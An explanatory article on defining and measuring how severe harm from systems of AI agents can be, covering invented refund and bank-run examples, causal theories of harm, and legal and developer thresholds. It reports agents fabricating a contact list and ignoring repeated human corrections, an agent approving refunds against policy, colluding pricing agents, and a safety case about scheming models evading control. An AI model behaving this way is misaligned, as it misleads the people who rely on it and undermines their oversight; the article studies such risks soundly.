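# How Severe Can Harm from a System of AI Agents Be? Defining, Measuring and Limiting It

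## What do agent, harm and severity mean here?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over several steps, such as looking up an order, issuing a payment or editing a file. Companies now run many agents side by side, and some let agents hand work to one another. Such a group can cause much more harm than any one of its actions would suggest. Severity is how bad that harm is if it happens, regardless of how often it happens. Security agencies, financial supervisors and AI researchers who write about this subject sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

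### Agents and systems of agents

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for its user, an agent acts, checks the result and changes course if the result is wrong (Gradient Institute, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step towards its task, acts on its environment with the tools available, observes the outcome, and starts again. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. "Plans" here means that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it.

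The loop matters for harm because an agent's wrong action takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence usually does nothing until a person acts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, likewise distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agentic AI, which can act without a person stepping in.

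A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages, share resources or act on the same environment. The link between them can be slight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the Australian government's summary of work by Reid and colleagues, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent made up a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had recently become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

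Coding assistants are the clearest current example of agents designed to work together. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberately connected agents were rare, though commercial coding tools were an exception. Such a tool splits a programming job into parts and starts a worker agent for each, and the workers run in parallel. The component that assigns the parts and combines the results is called the orchestrator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists what an orchestrator determines: how to merge the workers' outputs, whether it may override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops.

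Kim and colleagues define an agent system formally as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the communication topology and Ω the orchestration policy. The topology is the pattern of who receives whose output, and it can take several shapes:

- In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. Some customer-service systems are short chains, in which a router agent hands a query to a specialist.
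- In a star, which Kim and colleagues call centralized, every worker exchanges messages with the orchestrator only.
- In a full mesh, their decentralized case, every agent exchanges messages with every other.
- A hybrid adds some direct links between workers to a star.
- In an independent system the agents never communicate with one another, and a final component merely joins up their outputs.

A system of ten workers that each connect only to an orchestrator has ten links. If ten agents all connect to each other, there are 45 links, so a wrong message can spread by many more routes.

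Investigators work from the trace, the full record of a run's messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and decisions. For a system of agents, the trace has to combine each agent's own record with the messages between them. In the contact-list case, a log of the second agent alone would show a request and a new file, but not that the first agent had invented the list.

### An invented example: 200 refund agents

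The following case and its numbers are invented, but products of this kind exist. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes one that was added to Amazon Connect Customer, the set of customer-service agents that Amazon's cloud division sells.

A retailer runs 200 refund agents, all of them copies of one design, and all of them read the same policy document. Each agent may refund up to $100 without review by a person, and each handles 30 cases an hour. One day an employee edits the document and gets a line wrong, so that claims the retailer should reject now qualify for a full refund. The most this can cost is

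200 agents × 30 cases an hour × $100 = $600,000 an hour.

That is 6,000 refunds an hour, or $10,000 a minute, and every refund is within its limit. An auditor who checked one would find a permitted amount and a policy document that supports it.

The figure is a ceiling, and a forecast would be lower. It assumes that the wrong line affects every case and that each results in the maximum refund. If the line affects only one case in 20 and the average wrongful refund is $40, the loss is $12,000 an hour, a fiftieth of the ceiling. The retailer's accountant would plan around that lower figure, while someone asking how bad things can get needs the ceiling.

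These agents never exchange a message, but they share a resource, which is enough to make them a multi-agent system under the definition given above. Reid and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that agents can affect what other agents do or know, so 200 agents that only read a document would not qualify until one of them could write to it. The wider definition suits a study of severity better, since the $600,000 is the same under both. Reid and colleagues do recognise the danger that when many copies run from one specification, a single flaw can repeat identically in all of them.

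The agents in the invented example also follow their instructions exactly, but the policy they are told to apply is wrong. By contrast, Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, describes in Digital Today a customer-service agent that approved refunds against the company's policy.

### Hazard, harm, probability, severity and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is the wrong line in the document, which could stay there for a week without causing any harm if no customer filed a claim that it affected. The harm is the actual damage, which here is the money that goes to people with no right to it and whatever follows from that.

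Probability is how likely a harm is to occur within some period, and severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI risk, gives a typical definition of severity as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts, and cites a similar one from MITRE, a US research organisation. Neither definition includes probability. The risk of a given harm depends on both its probability and its severity, a standard usage that Reid and colleagues follow.

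Severity is different from probability and expected loss, though people often confuse them. Suppose the retailer discovers the wrong line after two hours at the ceiling rate. The severity is $1.2 million. If the chance of such an event is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss (probability times severity) is $12,000 a year. Now suppose a second employee proofreads every edit, and the chance falls to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss drops to $1,200 a year, so the risk is smaller. But the severity is still $1.2 million, because the retailer loses that much if the proofreader misses the error. An alarm that cut the two hours to ten minutes would reduce the severity to $100,000 but wouldn't make wrong lines less frequent.

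### Four aspects of severity

Severity has several parts, and two harms of equal size in dollars can differ badly in the others.

**Magnitude** is the amount of damage, measured in whatever unit fits, such as dollars lost, records exposed or people injured. The refund example is simple because all the damage is in dollars. If a system leaks medical files and also loses money, the harm has at least two magnitudes, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

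**Reach**, often called the blast radius in security guidance, covers the accounts, records, systems or money that a harmful action can touch. Permissions determine it far more than the task does, as a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates. An organisation connects an agent that sorts customer-support tickets to a scheduling component from another supplier, and an attacker takes over that component. The agent still relies on access decisions made at start-up, and little separates it from neighbouring agents, so the attacker can get from the scheduling component to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

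Some definitions of severity include reach, and others treat it separately. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, treat reach as a separate factor that multiplies severity in their preliminary study, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They borrow the split from credit risk, where a bank multiplies the share of a loan it would lose by the amount outstanding. Severity in their sense is closer to the damage per unit exposed. In the broader sense, which suits a question about total harm, severity is the whole loss, and reach is one of the factors that determine it.

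**Reversibility** is the degree to which people can undo the harm. The retailer can cancel refunds that are still pending and ask customers to return the rest, though that doesn't always work. It cannot take back a customer's home address once an agent has sent it to a stranger. Reid and colleagues point out that once an action or a piece of data crosses into another organisation, the sender can no longer reverse it alone, and any remedy then takes as long as the people or legal processes involved. For a refund, this happens when the money reaches the customer's bank account.

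**Duration** is how long the harm continues. At the ceiling rate, an error that lasts through an eight-hour night shift costs $4.8 million. Duration can also be most of the damage by itself, as in the outage of Amazon's retail site in March 2026. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, it blocked checkout, account access and pricing for millions of customers for six hours. (Amazon denies that faulty AI-written code was the cause, so the case illustrates duration and reach better than it illustrates harm from agents.)

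The four aspects are related. An error that lasts longer costs more, and it is harder to reverse because some customers will have spent the money by the next morning.

### Systematic and systemic risk

*Systematic* and *systemic* have different meanings in this field. Nagaraj and Lee take *systematic* from portfolio theory, where it describes risk that is shared across a group and so does not average out. They take *systemic* from the study of financial stability, where it describes risk to the system as a whole.

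The refund agents illustrate the first idea. Suppose each agent makes occasional mistakes, independently of the others, and wrongly refunds $100 in 1% of cases. With 6,000 cases an hour, the retailer loses about $6,000 an hour to 60 wrongful refunds. Because the mistakes are independent, the number of wrongful refunds stays between 45 and 75 in roughly 19 hours out of 20. Now suppose the agents make no mistakes of their own, but during one hour in every 100, an error in the policy document causes a wrongful $100 refund in every case. The average loss is still $6,000 an hour, but the retailer loses $600,000 in one hour and nothing in the other 99. This loss is systematic. If the retailer doubles the number of agents and cases, the total loss from independent mistakes becomes even more predictable relative to its size, while the systematic loss in the bad hour doubles to $1.2 million.

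Whether it is also systemic depends on how much of the system it damages. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) traces the term to finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, and uses it for damaging events that affect an entire system of interacting agents or large parts of it. A retailer with large reserves can absorb $600,000 and keep operating, so its bad hour is systematic but not systemic. It would become systemic for the retailer if the refunds emptied the account that pays wages and suppliers. It could become systemic for a whole market if hundreds of retailers rented the same agents, with the same policy template, from one supplier. A systemic event can also happen without a shared fault, for instance when a single agent has permission to lock the payment ledger on which everything else depends.

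Nagaraj and Lee argue that the two coincide when many agents run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that underlies many products. All the agents then share any fault in the model, and that fault may be large enough to threaten the whole system. Their argument is about structure, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. None of the numbers comes from a real deployment.

A third term, system-level harm, is broader than either. It covers all the harm the system causes, whatever its size, though researchers define its boundary differently. For example, six wrongful refunds from six agents might add up to $600 of system-level harm, but that harm would not be systemic.

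### Three questions

The refund example raises three questions, and the answers to them are much less tidy than its arithmetic.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A single $100 refund looks like such a task, and the loss becomes apparent only when the refunds are added up. Whoever assesses the harm must decide whether to count only the money or also the delay to honest customers, who wait for weeks because the retailer has frozen all refunds while it investigates.

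The retailer knows in advance three of the factors that determine how large the harm can get, since it chose the number of agents, their speed and the $100 limit. It doesn't know how many hours will pass before anyone notices the error, and the harm grows in proportion to that number. The calculation also assumes that the error stays in one document. If the agents could write to the document as well as read it, one agent's mistake could become an instruction to the other 199.

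The $100 limit applies only to individual refunds, so the system can still issue 6,000 refunds an hour. Limiting the total requires a check that adds up the payments of all 200 agents, and that check works only as long as no agent can pay by another route.

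## When is a harm the system's and not one output's?

The retailer with 200 refund agents can find its whole loss by adding up the wrongful refunds, because each one costs $100 whatever the other agents do. In many systems the cost of one action depends on the others, and then the total can be far from the sum of its parts. Researchers have no agreed definition of system-level harm for such cases. There are four candidates:

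- the sum of the harms that single outputs cause;
- the difference between the world with the deployment and a stated baseline;
- the breach of a limit that someone has set for the whole system;
- a large-scale effect that arises only because agents interact.

### Three votes and a thousand withdrawals

Two invented cases show how these definitions differ. In the first, a company has three agents check each large invoice and pays if at least two approve. A fraudster submits a fake invoice for $90,000, all three agents approve it, and the company pays. If any one agent had rejected the invoice, the other two approvals would still have released the payment. Courts often use the but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. By that test, none of the three approvals caused the loss. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption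 and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports that the term commonly means that two or more distinct sets of causes each suffice for the outcome.

The other case is a bank run. A bank has 2,000 customers with $50,000 each, so it owes them $100 million. It holds $20 million in cash and $85 million in loans, which leaves $5 million for its owners. Half the customers use an agent to manage their money, and each agent has permission to move the full balance. One morning all 1,000 agents do so. The bank pays out its $20 million in cash and raises the other $30 million by quickly selling $40 million of loans at 75 cents on the dollar, a loss of $10 million. The owners' $5 million is gone, and the bank has $45 million of loans left to repay the $50 million it owes the other 1,000 customers.

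The bank could have survived 700 withdrawals but not 701. No single agent decided the outcome, since the bank would also have failed with 999 withdrawals.

### Adding up single outputs

To add up the harm from individual outputs, an assessor needs a figure for each one, and there are at least two ways to get it. The assessor could consider each of the panel's three approvals in isolation. One approval alone releases nothing, so its harm is zero. The assessor could instead check what happens when one approval is removed from the three. The loss still occurs, so that approval's harm is again zero. Both methods give a total of zero, although the system caused a loss of $90,000.

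For the bank, the two methods disagree. A single withdrawal by itself comes out of cash and costs nobody anything, so the sum is again zero. Removing one withdrawal from the thousand saves the bank $16,667, because it can then keep some of the loans it would have sold at a discount. A thousand times $16,667 is $16.7 million, well above the actual loss of $10 million. The second method overcounts because it assigns $16,667 to every withdrawal, even though cash covers the first 400 and only the last 600 force the bank to sell loans.

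Assigning costs to the withdrawals in the order they happened does give the right total, with nothing for the first 400 and $16,667 for each of the rest. But an agent's share then depends on whether it acted at 9:00 or at 9:05. So the costs can safely be added up only when each output's cost is independent of the others, as with the refunds.

### Comparing with a world without the act

The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm is a comparison: an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number. In simplified notation, the harm of an action is

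h = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)).

Here y is what actually happened, and y\* is each outcome that could have followed if the agent had taken some default action instead. P(y\*) is the probability of that outcome given everything observed, and U measures how well off the affected person is. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better.

Their motivating example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment's harm is zero and the second's is 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered on their own.

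Richens and colleagues also prove that the expected gain from an action over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An operator who reports only the net figure can therefore conceal harm. Suppose the panel missed the fake $90,000 invoice, which a human clerk would have caught, but stopped other fake invoices worth $1 million that the clerk would have missed. The panel's net effect is a gain of $910,000, but the harm is still $90,000.

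For a single approval in the panel, with rejection as the default, the formula gives zero harm, as the but-for test does, because the payment goes out either way. If an assessor treats the whole panel as one agent whose default is to reject, the harm is $90,000. Richens and colleagues cover the simplest case, one agent and one action, and leave several agents as an extension. Their formula gives the right total once somebody has drawn the boundary around the panel, but it doesn't determine where to draw it.

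Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, judge the outcome against a default utility, a level of well-being, instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter's income depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. The act and its effect on the waiter's earnings are the same in both countries, so the difference comes entirely from the default utility.

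This matters for agents that follow instructions. Beckers and colleagues object that, if the default action is the standard procedure, anyone who follows the procedure causes no harm, even a doctor whose patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction to a correctly chosen medicine. The refund agents are in the doctor's position. With "apply the policy document" as the default action, the retailer's $600,000 an hour counts as no harm at all. With a default under which the retailer keeps money it doesn't owe, the loss counts in full. (An assessor could also choose another default action, which Richens and colleagues would allow.)

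In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three authors give the size of a harm as

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) that of the outcome under an alternative, and d the default. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. Suppose a diner owes a customary tip of $20, has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm to the waiter is $4, because $5 was the most the diner could have given.

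Under this approach, the two treatments have harms of 16% and 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues calculate 0% and 10%. The first treatment now counts as harmful because some patients who die after it would have survived with the second. Beckers and colleagues think no treatment is the wrong default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. Both calculations use the same data, so a figure for harm means little unless the default is stated.

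### Acts that harm only together

Beckers and colleagues also replace the but-for test. They take their definition of a cause from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). A set of events caused an outcome if the outcome would change had those events gone differently, while any chosen other facts stayed as they actually were. The set must also be minimal, meaning that it contains no event the result doesn't need. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

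On the panel, changing A's vote alone leaves two approvals, so the payment still goes out. Changing both A's and B's votes leaves only one, so the company keeps its money. A and B together are therefore a cause, and so are the other two pairs. If the default is that the company keeps its $90,000, the formula gives a harm of $90,000 for each pair. Each pair accounts for the same $90,000, so an assessor who added them up would overstate the harm as $270,000.

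The pattern holds for larger groups. *What caused what?* (2017) discusses Halpern's example of an election won by 11 votes to 0, in which every set of six voters is a joint cause. In the bank run, every set of 300 agents is a joint cause, because without them the bank would have faced 700 withdrawals and survived.

The verdict on a single agent varies more with the definition of cause. Two earlier versions of Halpern's definition make each of the 11 voters a cause individually. Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) takes up Halpern's suggestion to read "part of a cause" as "cause", which has the same effect. The order of events also matters. Suppose the trace shows that B's approval came second and released the money, and that C's approval arrived a moment later. Halpern's method can now hold fixed the fact that C's vote released nothing. With that fixed, a rejection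 by A would have stopped the payment, so A is a cause individually. B is too, but C is no longer even part of a cause. The company loses $90,000 whether the votes are simultaneous or in this order, and an investigator without time stamps couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for a similar view of joint acts in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim, neither shooter makes the victim worse off. Parfit held that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act by itself, because an act that harms nobody can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group that does the harm is the smallest one that would have spared the victim if all its members had acted differently. On the panel, that group is any two of the three agents.

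Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to every victim's pain. Similarly, in the bank run, the thousandth withdrawal costs each remaining customer about $22 out of $50,000, while the thousand together cost each of them $5,000. Parfit's claim supports attributing the harm to the set of acts. But it concerns which acts are wrong, so it doesn't yield a dollar figure, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent can do wrong in this sense.

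### Breaching a limit

A limit for the whole system is easier to check than a counterfactual. The company might bar its agents from paying more than $50,000 a day to suppliers whose identity nobody has confirmed. Paying the fake invoice breaches that limit, whichever agents approved it.

The bank run is a harder case because the agents work for a thousand different customers, none of whom can set a limit for the others. The bank or its supervisor could set one. Suppose it requires cash to stay above 10% of deposits. The 223rd withdrawal would breach that limit, but nobody would lose money until the 401st. The breach is therefore an excellent warning, but it doesn't work as a definition of harm because it occurs here before anyone is harmed.

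Harm can also occur without a breach. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour by agents, which departs from what people expect of them, from unlawful and criminal behaviour. Its example of deviance is two agents that collude on an online marketplace and distort its prices without breaking an explicit rule. Buyers overpay, but no limit is breached unless someone had already set one on prices. A breach also doesn't establish how severe the harm is, since payments of $51,000 and $5 million both exceed a $50,000 limit. Assessing severity still requires measuring the loss.

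### Effects that arise only from interaction

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is the fullest attempt to define harm by its origin. It calls behaviour emergent if it arises through the interaction of a system's components and nobody could deduce or explain it from the components alone. Its definition of systemic risk covers damage to all or much of the system, as well as possible serious damage to social values, assets or goods. Legal definitions of systemic risk also include a condition of scale.

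The study uses a literature review and two imagined futures to identify 17 risks in seven categories. In one future, agents trade electricity in a smart grid. In the other, one welfare agency's agent marks a citizen's application as high-risk, other agencies' agents adopt the mark, and the citizen gets worse treatment everywhere. These mechanisms are plausible, but the study presents them as exploratory and doesn't estimate how large any of the harms would be.

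Under this definition, the panel's mistake is not a systemic harm. A loss of $90,000 leaves the company intact, and if the agents vote without seeing each other's votes, they interact only through the rule that counts the votes.

The bank run is large enough, and it can involve the right kind of interaction. If agents withdraw because they see others withdrawing, each withdrawal prompts more. The Fraunhofer study treats such one-way reinforcement between a system and its parts as unstable, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. The closest thing it describes to a bank run is "emergent distrust", in which some agents lose confidence in the rest and destroy the system by leaving it. Each agent in a bank run may be acting sensibly, since one that stays put while 999 others withdraw costs its customer almost $5,000.

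But suppose the thousand agents ignore one another and all withdraw money on the same morning because they have wages to pay. The bank fails in the same way and loses the same $10 million. Whether this counts as interaction depends on how one reads the word, since the agents affect each other only through the bank's cash. The refund agents are more clearly excluded, because they can cost the retailer $600,000 an hour without interacting at all. The condition that nobody could deduce the behaviour is also a problem. A few lines of arithmetic show that this bank fails at the 701st withdrawal, so on a strict reading its failure isn't emergent.

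The definition is more useful for deciding what to test. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) note that some multi-agent hazards are absent when agents operate individually, and list collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents. For the underlying causes, they cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which identifies seven risk factors.

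Some experiments support this. The Fraunhofer study reports work by Erisken and colleagues in which combining the results of language models tested alone could not predict how they would behave as a group. It also reports a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which agents share a resource that they can exhaust, much as the withdrawals exhaust the bank's cash. Only the most advanced of the 15 models tested ever sustained the resource, and the best survival rate was below 54%. Those were 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment does show how to test for this kind of failure, which testing one agent at a time would miss.

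### Boundary, baseline and whose losses count

Of the four definitions, only the difference from a baseline gives the right total in both cases, $90,000 and $10 million. It is the best one for measuring severity, provided that the assessor specifies which agents belong to the system, what would have happened without their actions, and whose losses count. As the bank run shows, these choices can change the result from the full loss to nothing. Experimenters often compare the traces of two runs instead of measuring losses against a baseline, but the difference between traces is only a proxy for harm.

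| Agents inside the boundary | What happens in the baseline | Extra loss to the bank and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Nobody withdraws | $10.0 million |
| All 1,000 | People withdraw from 500 of the accounts | $8.3 million |
| All 1,000 | People withdraw from all 1,000 accounts | $0 |
| 250 from one supplier | Those 250 accounts stay put | $4.2 million |
| One | That account stays put | $16,667 |

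The supplier of 250 agents could truthfully say that the bank would have failed without them, since 750 withdrawals were enough. If four suppliers had provided 250 agents each, all four could say the same. Measuring money instead of failure helps, because each supplier is then assigned $4.2 million. But the four amounts add up to $16.7 million, the same overcount as before. The boundary has to include all the agents whose actions combine to produce the loss, even when no single company runs them.

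The harm from the panel depends just as much on the baseline. It is $90,000 if the company would otherwise have had a careful clerk check the invoices, and zero if it would have paid every invoice unchecked.

Beckers and colleagues analyse a similar dispute about a self-driving car. The car steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, which injures the driver, Bob, less badly than a collision with the vehicle would have. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or not intervening, and concludes that the car prevented something worse. Bob argues that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right, but they use their model to show that the two sides disagree about which alternatives were available. An operator can avoid much of this argument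 by fixing the baseline before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows which choice will favour them.

The size of the harm depends on whose losses count. The customers whose agents withdrew lost nothing, so a supplier that looks only at its own users would report no harm. The remaining customers lost $5 million and the owners another $5 million, while the buyers of the loans gained $10 million, if the borrowers repay in full. The gains and losses sum to zero, but few people would conclude that the bank run did no harm. Both formal accounts avoid that conclusion if one works out each person's loss before adding, because the "max" in each formula stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

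Simply adding up harm across people has problems. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a claim by the philosopher Alastair Norcross that most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. No sum can reproduce that judgement, because if each headache counts for anything, enough of them will outweigh the death. A sum also leaves out how harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues propose naming in advance the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share, and adding a penalty to the total if the average harm in such a group exceeds the general average by more than a set amount. The average loss is $2,500 across all 2,000 bank customers and $5,000 among those without agents, so the penalty would apply if the threshold were $2,000.

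### Does anyone remain responsible?

One objection to treating the panel or the thousand agents as one unit is that if the system caused the harm, then it seems nobody in particular did, and every supplier and operator can blame the others.

The usual reply is that measuring a harm and assigning blame for it are separate tasks. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) shows how to separate them by defining an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. By the same calculation, each agent on the panel has a degree of 1/2, and each agent in the bank run has a degree of 1/300. The degrees for an outcome need not add up to 1. The panel's three add up to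 1.5, and the bank run's thousand add up to more than 3.

In Chockler and Halpern's account, blame also depends on what the actor knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that moral responsibility also depends on other factors, including the actor's intentions and available alternatives.

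The reply holds for measurement, since the company lost $90,000 no matter who is held responsible. But the practical worry behind the objection remains, because each agent's degree of responsibility shrinks as the group grows. If the company replaced its panel with 101 agents and a majority rule, and all of them approved the fake invoice, each agent's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/51 while the loss stayed the same. Redundant agents can dilute responsibility only among themselves, however. Somebody at the company decided that the agents' votes were enough to release $90,000 without a phone call to the supplier. If a call would have exposed the fraud, that decision passes the ordinary but-for test, however many agents voted.

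## How severe is severe, in law and in safety frameworks?

A loss of $90,000 matters a great deal to the company with the invoice panel, but no regulator would call it a catastrophe. Lawmakers and AI developers need thresholds of harm to determine when duties to report, to prepare or to hold back a model begin. The thresholds they have chosen range from a single death to thousands, and some have no number.

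### From one death to a million

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two notions of severity. One is the serious incident, which leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act sets no minimum financial loss.

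The act sets no numerical threshold of harm for its other notion, systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) summarises the elements of systemic risk as high-impact capabilities, effects across the market, and propagation along the value chain (the businesses between a model's developer and its users). The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

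The compute threshold measures what went into a model, which is a poor guide to how much harm a deployment can do. The 200 refund agents could run on a model far below the threshold and still lose $600,000 an hour. Hacker and colleagues object that the threshold can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure, and that the act does not account for interactions between agents. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, where the duties of large platforms begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold that at least measures reach. Their own criteria for systemic risk are the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility and complexity, again without numbers.

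Some American states do use numbers. California's SB 53 (2025) covers the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and single-incident condition, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The paper also gives the "severe" level used by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a UK government body.

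The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, set a much higher threshold for severe harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), has the highest threshold for deaths.

| Text | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | No amount | Each incident counts separately |
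| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | No amount | No |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries | Over $1 billion in property | Yes |
| UK NPSA, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
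| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | No, total over five years |

An incident that destroyed $50 billion of property would be 50 times the dollar threshold in California and New York, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anyone who reports that a system "cannot cause severe harm" therefore has to say whose definition they mean.

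### What counts as a single incident

SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", and for a fleet of agents that definition can matter more than the $1 billion threshold. Suppose a supplier rents the refund agents to 1,000 retailers, 200 to each, along with a policy template that contains the wrong line. At the ceiling rate, the retailers together lose $600 million an hour and pass $1 billion after 100 minutes.

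A total loss of $1 billion could count as ten million incidents of $100 if each loss is an incident, 1,000 incidents of $1 million if losses are grouped by victim, or one incident of $1 billion if they are grouped by cause. Insurers are familiar with this counting problem because many policies cap the payment for each occurrence.

Counting by cause makes the most sense for a shared fault, and it matches ordinary usage. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and people call that one outage. *Lessons from External Review* puts the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the article it cites gives a cost of up to £2.3 billion, so the paper's figure is closer to an upper estimate than a minimum. An outage like this might still not meet the American thresholds, because they count property damage and much of the loss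 is lost business.

A workable rule would count losses as one incident if a fault took effect at a definite time and correcting it beforehand would have prevented all of them. The losses from the supplier's template would therefore be one incident. If the 1,000 retailers had each written their own document and made the same mistake by chance, there would be 1,000 incidents, although the total loss would be the same. A model update that raised the share of wrongful refunds from 1% to 3% would also be one incident, and its size would be the loss from the extra two percentage points, or $12,000 an hour for each retailer.

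The rule misses losses from a steady rate of error. If the agents have always wrongly refunded $100 in 1% of cases, each retailer loses $6,000 an hour, and 1,000 retailers lose about $53 billion a year. Because nothing went wrong on any particular day, each wrong refund is a separate incident of $100. A single-incident condition is meant for sudden events, and lawmakers may have good reasons to deal with steady losses through consumer or product law instead, so the condition shouldn't serve as a general definition of severe harm. The survey's five-year total would count the retailers' losses, which at $53 billion a year would be catastrophic in less than two years.

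Deaths raise a further difficulty. Imagine that one scheduling agent, in use at 60 hospitals, delays urgent treatment and that one patient dies at each. Under the EU's definition every death is a serious incident, but 60 separate reports may never reveal the common cause. Under the American thresholds the 60 deaths exceed 50 only if someone has already connected them. (SB 53 would probably not apply anyway, since a scheduling error is neither a crime nor an escape from control. The same goes for the refund agents.)

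### A safety case without a threshold

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. To cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

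Six outside reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, spent about four person-months on this argument and found no definition of severe harm in it. In a separate paper, DeepMind researchers had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. They excluded any harm that happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash, because human drivers also have fatal crashes all the time. Excluding a single crash is reasonable, but the same rule would exclude the $53 billion a year in wrongful refunds.

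The reviewers answered that without a consensus in society, the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. Their argument is stronger. DeepMind is right that a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm society will accept, but stating a threshold only makes the company's claim checkable and leaves that decision open. Without one, if a scheming model caused a loss of $400 million, nobody could tell from DeepMind's safety case whether its central claim had failed.

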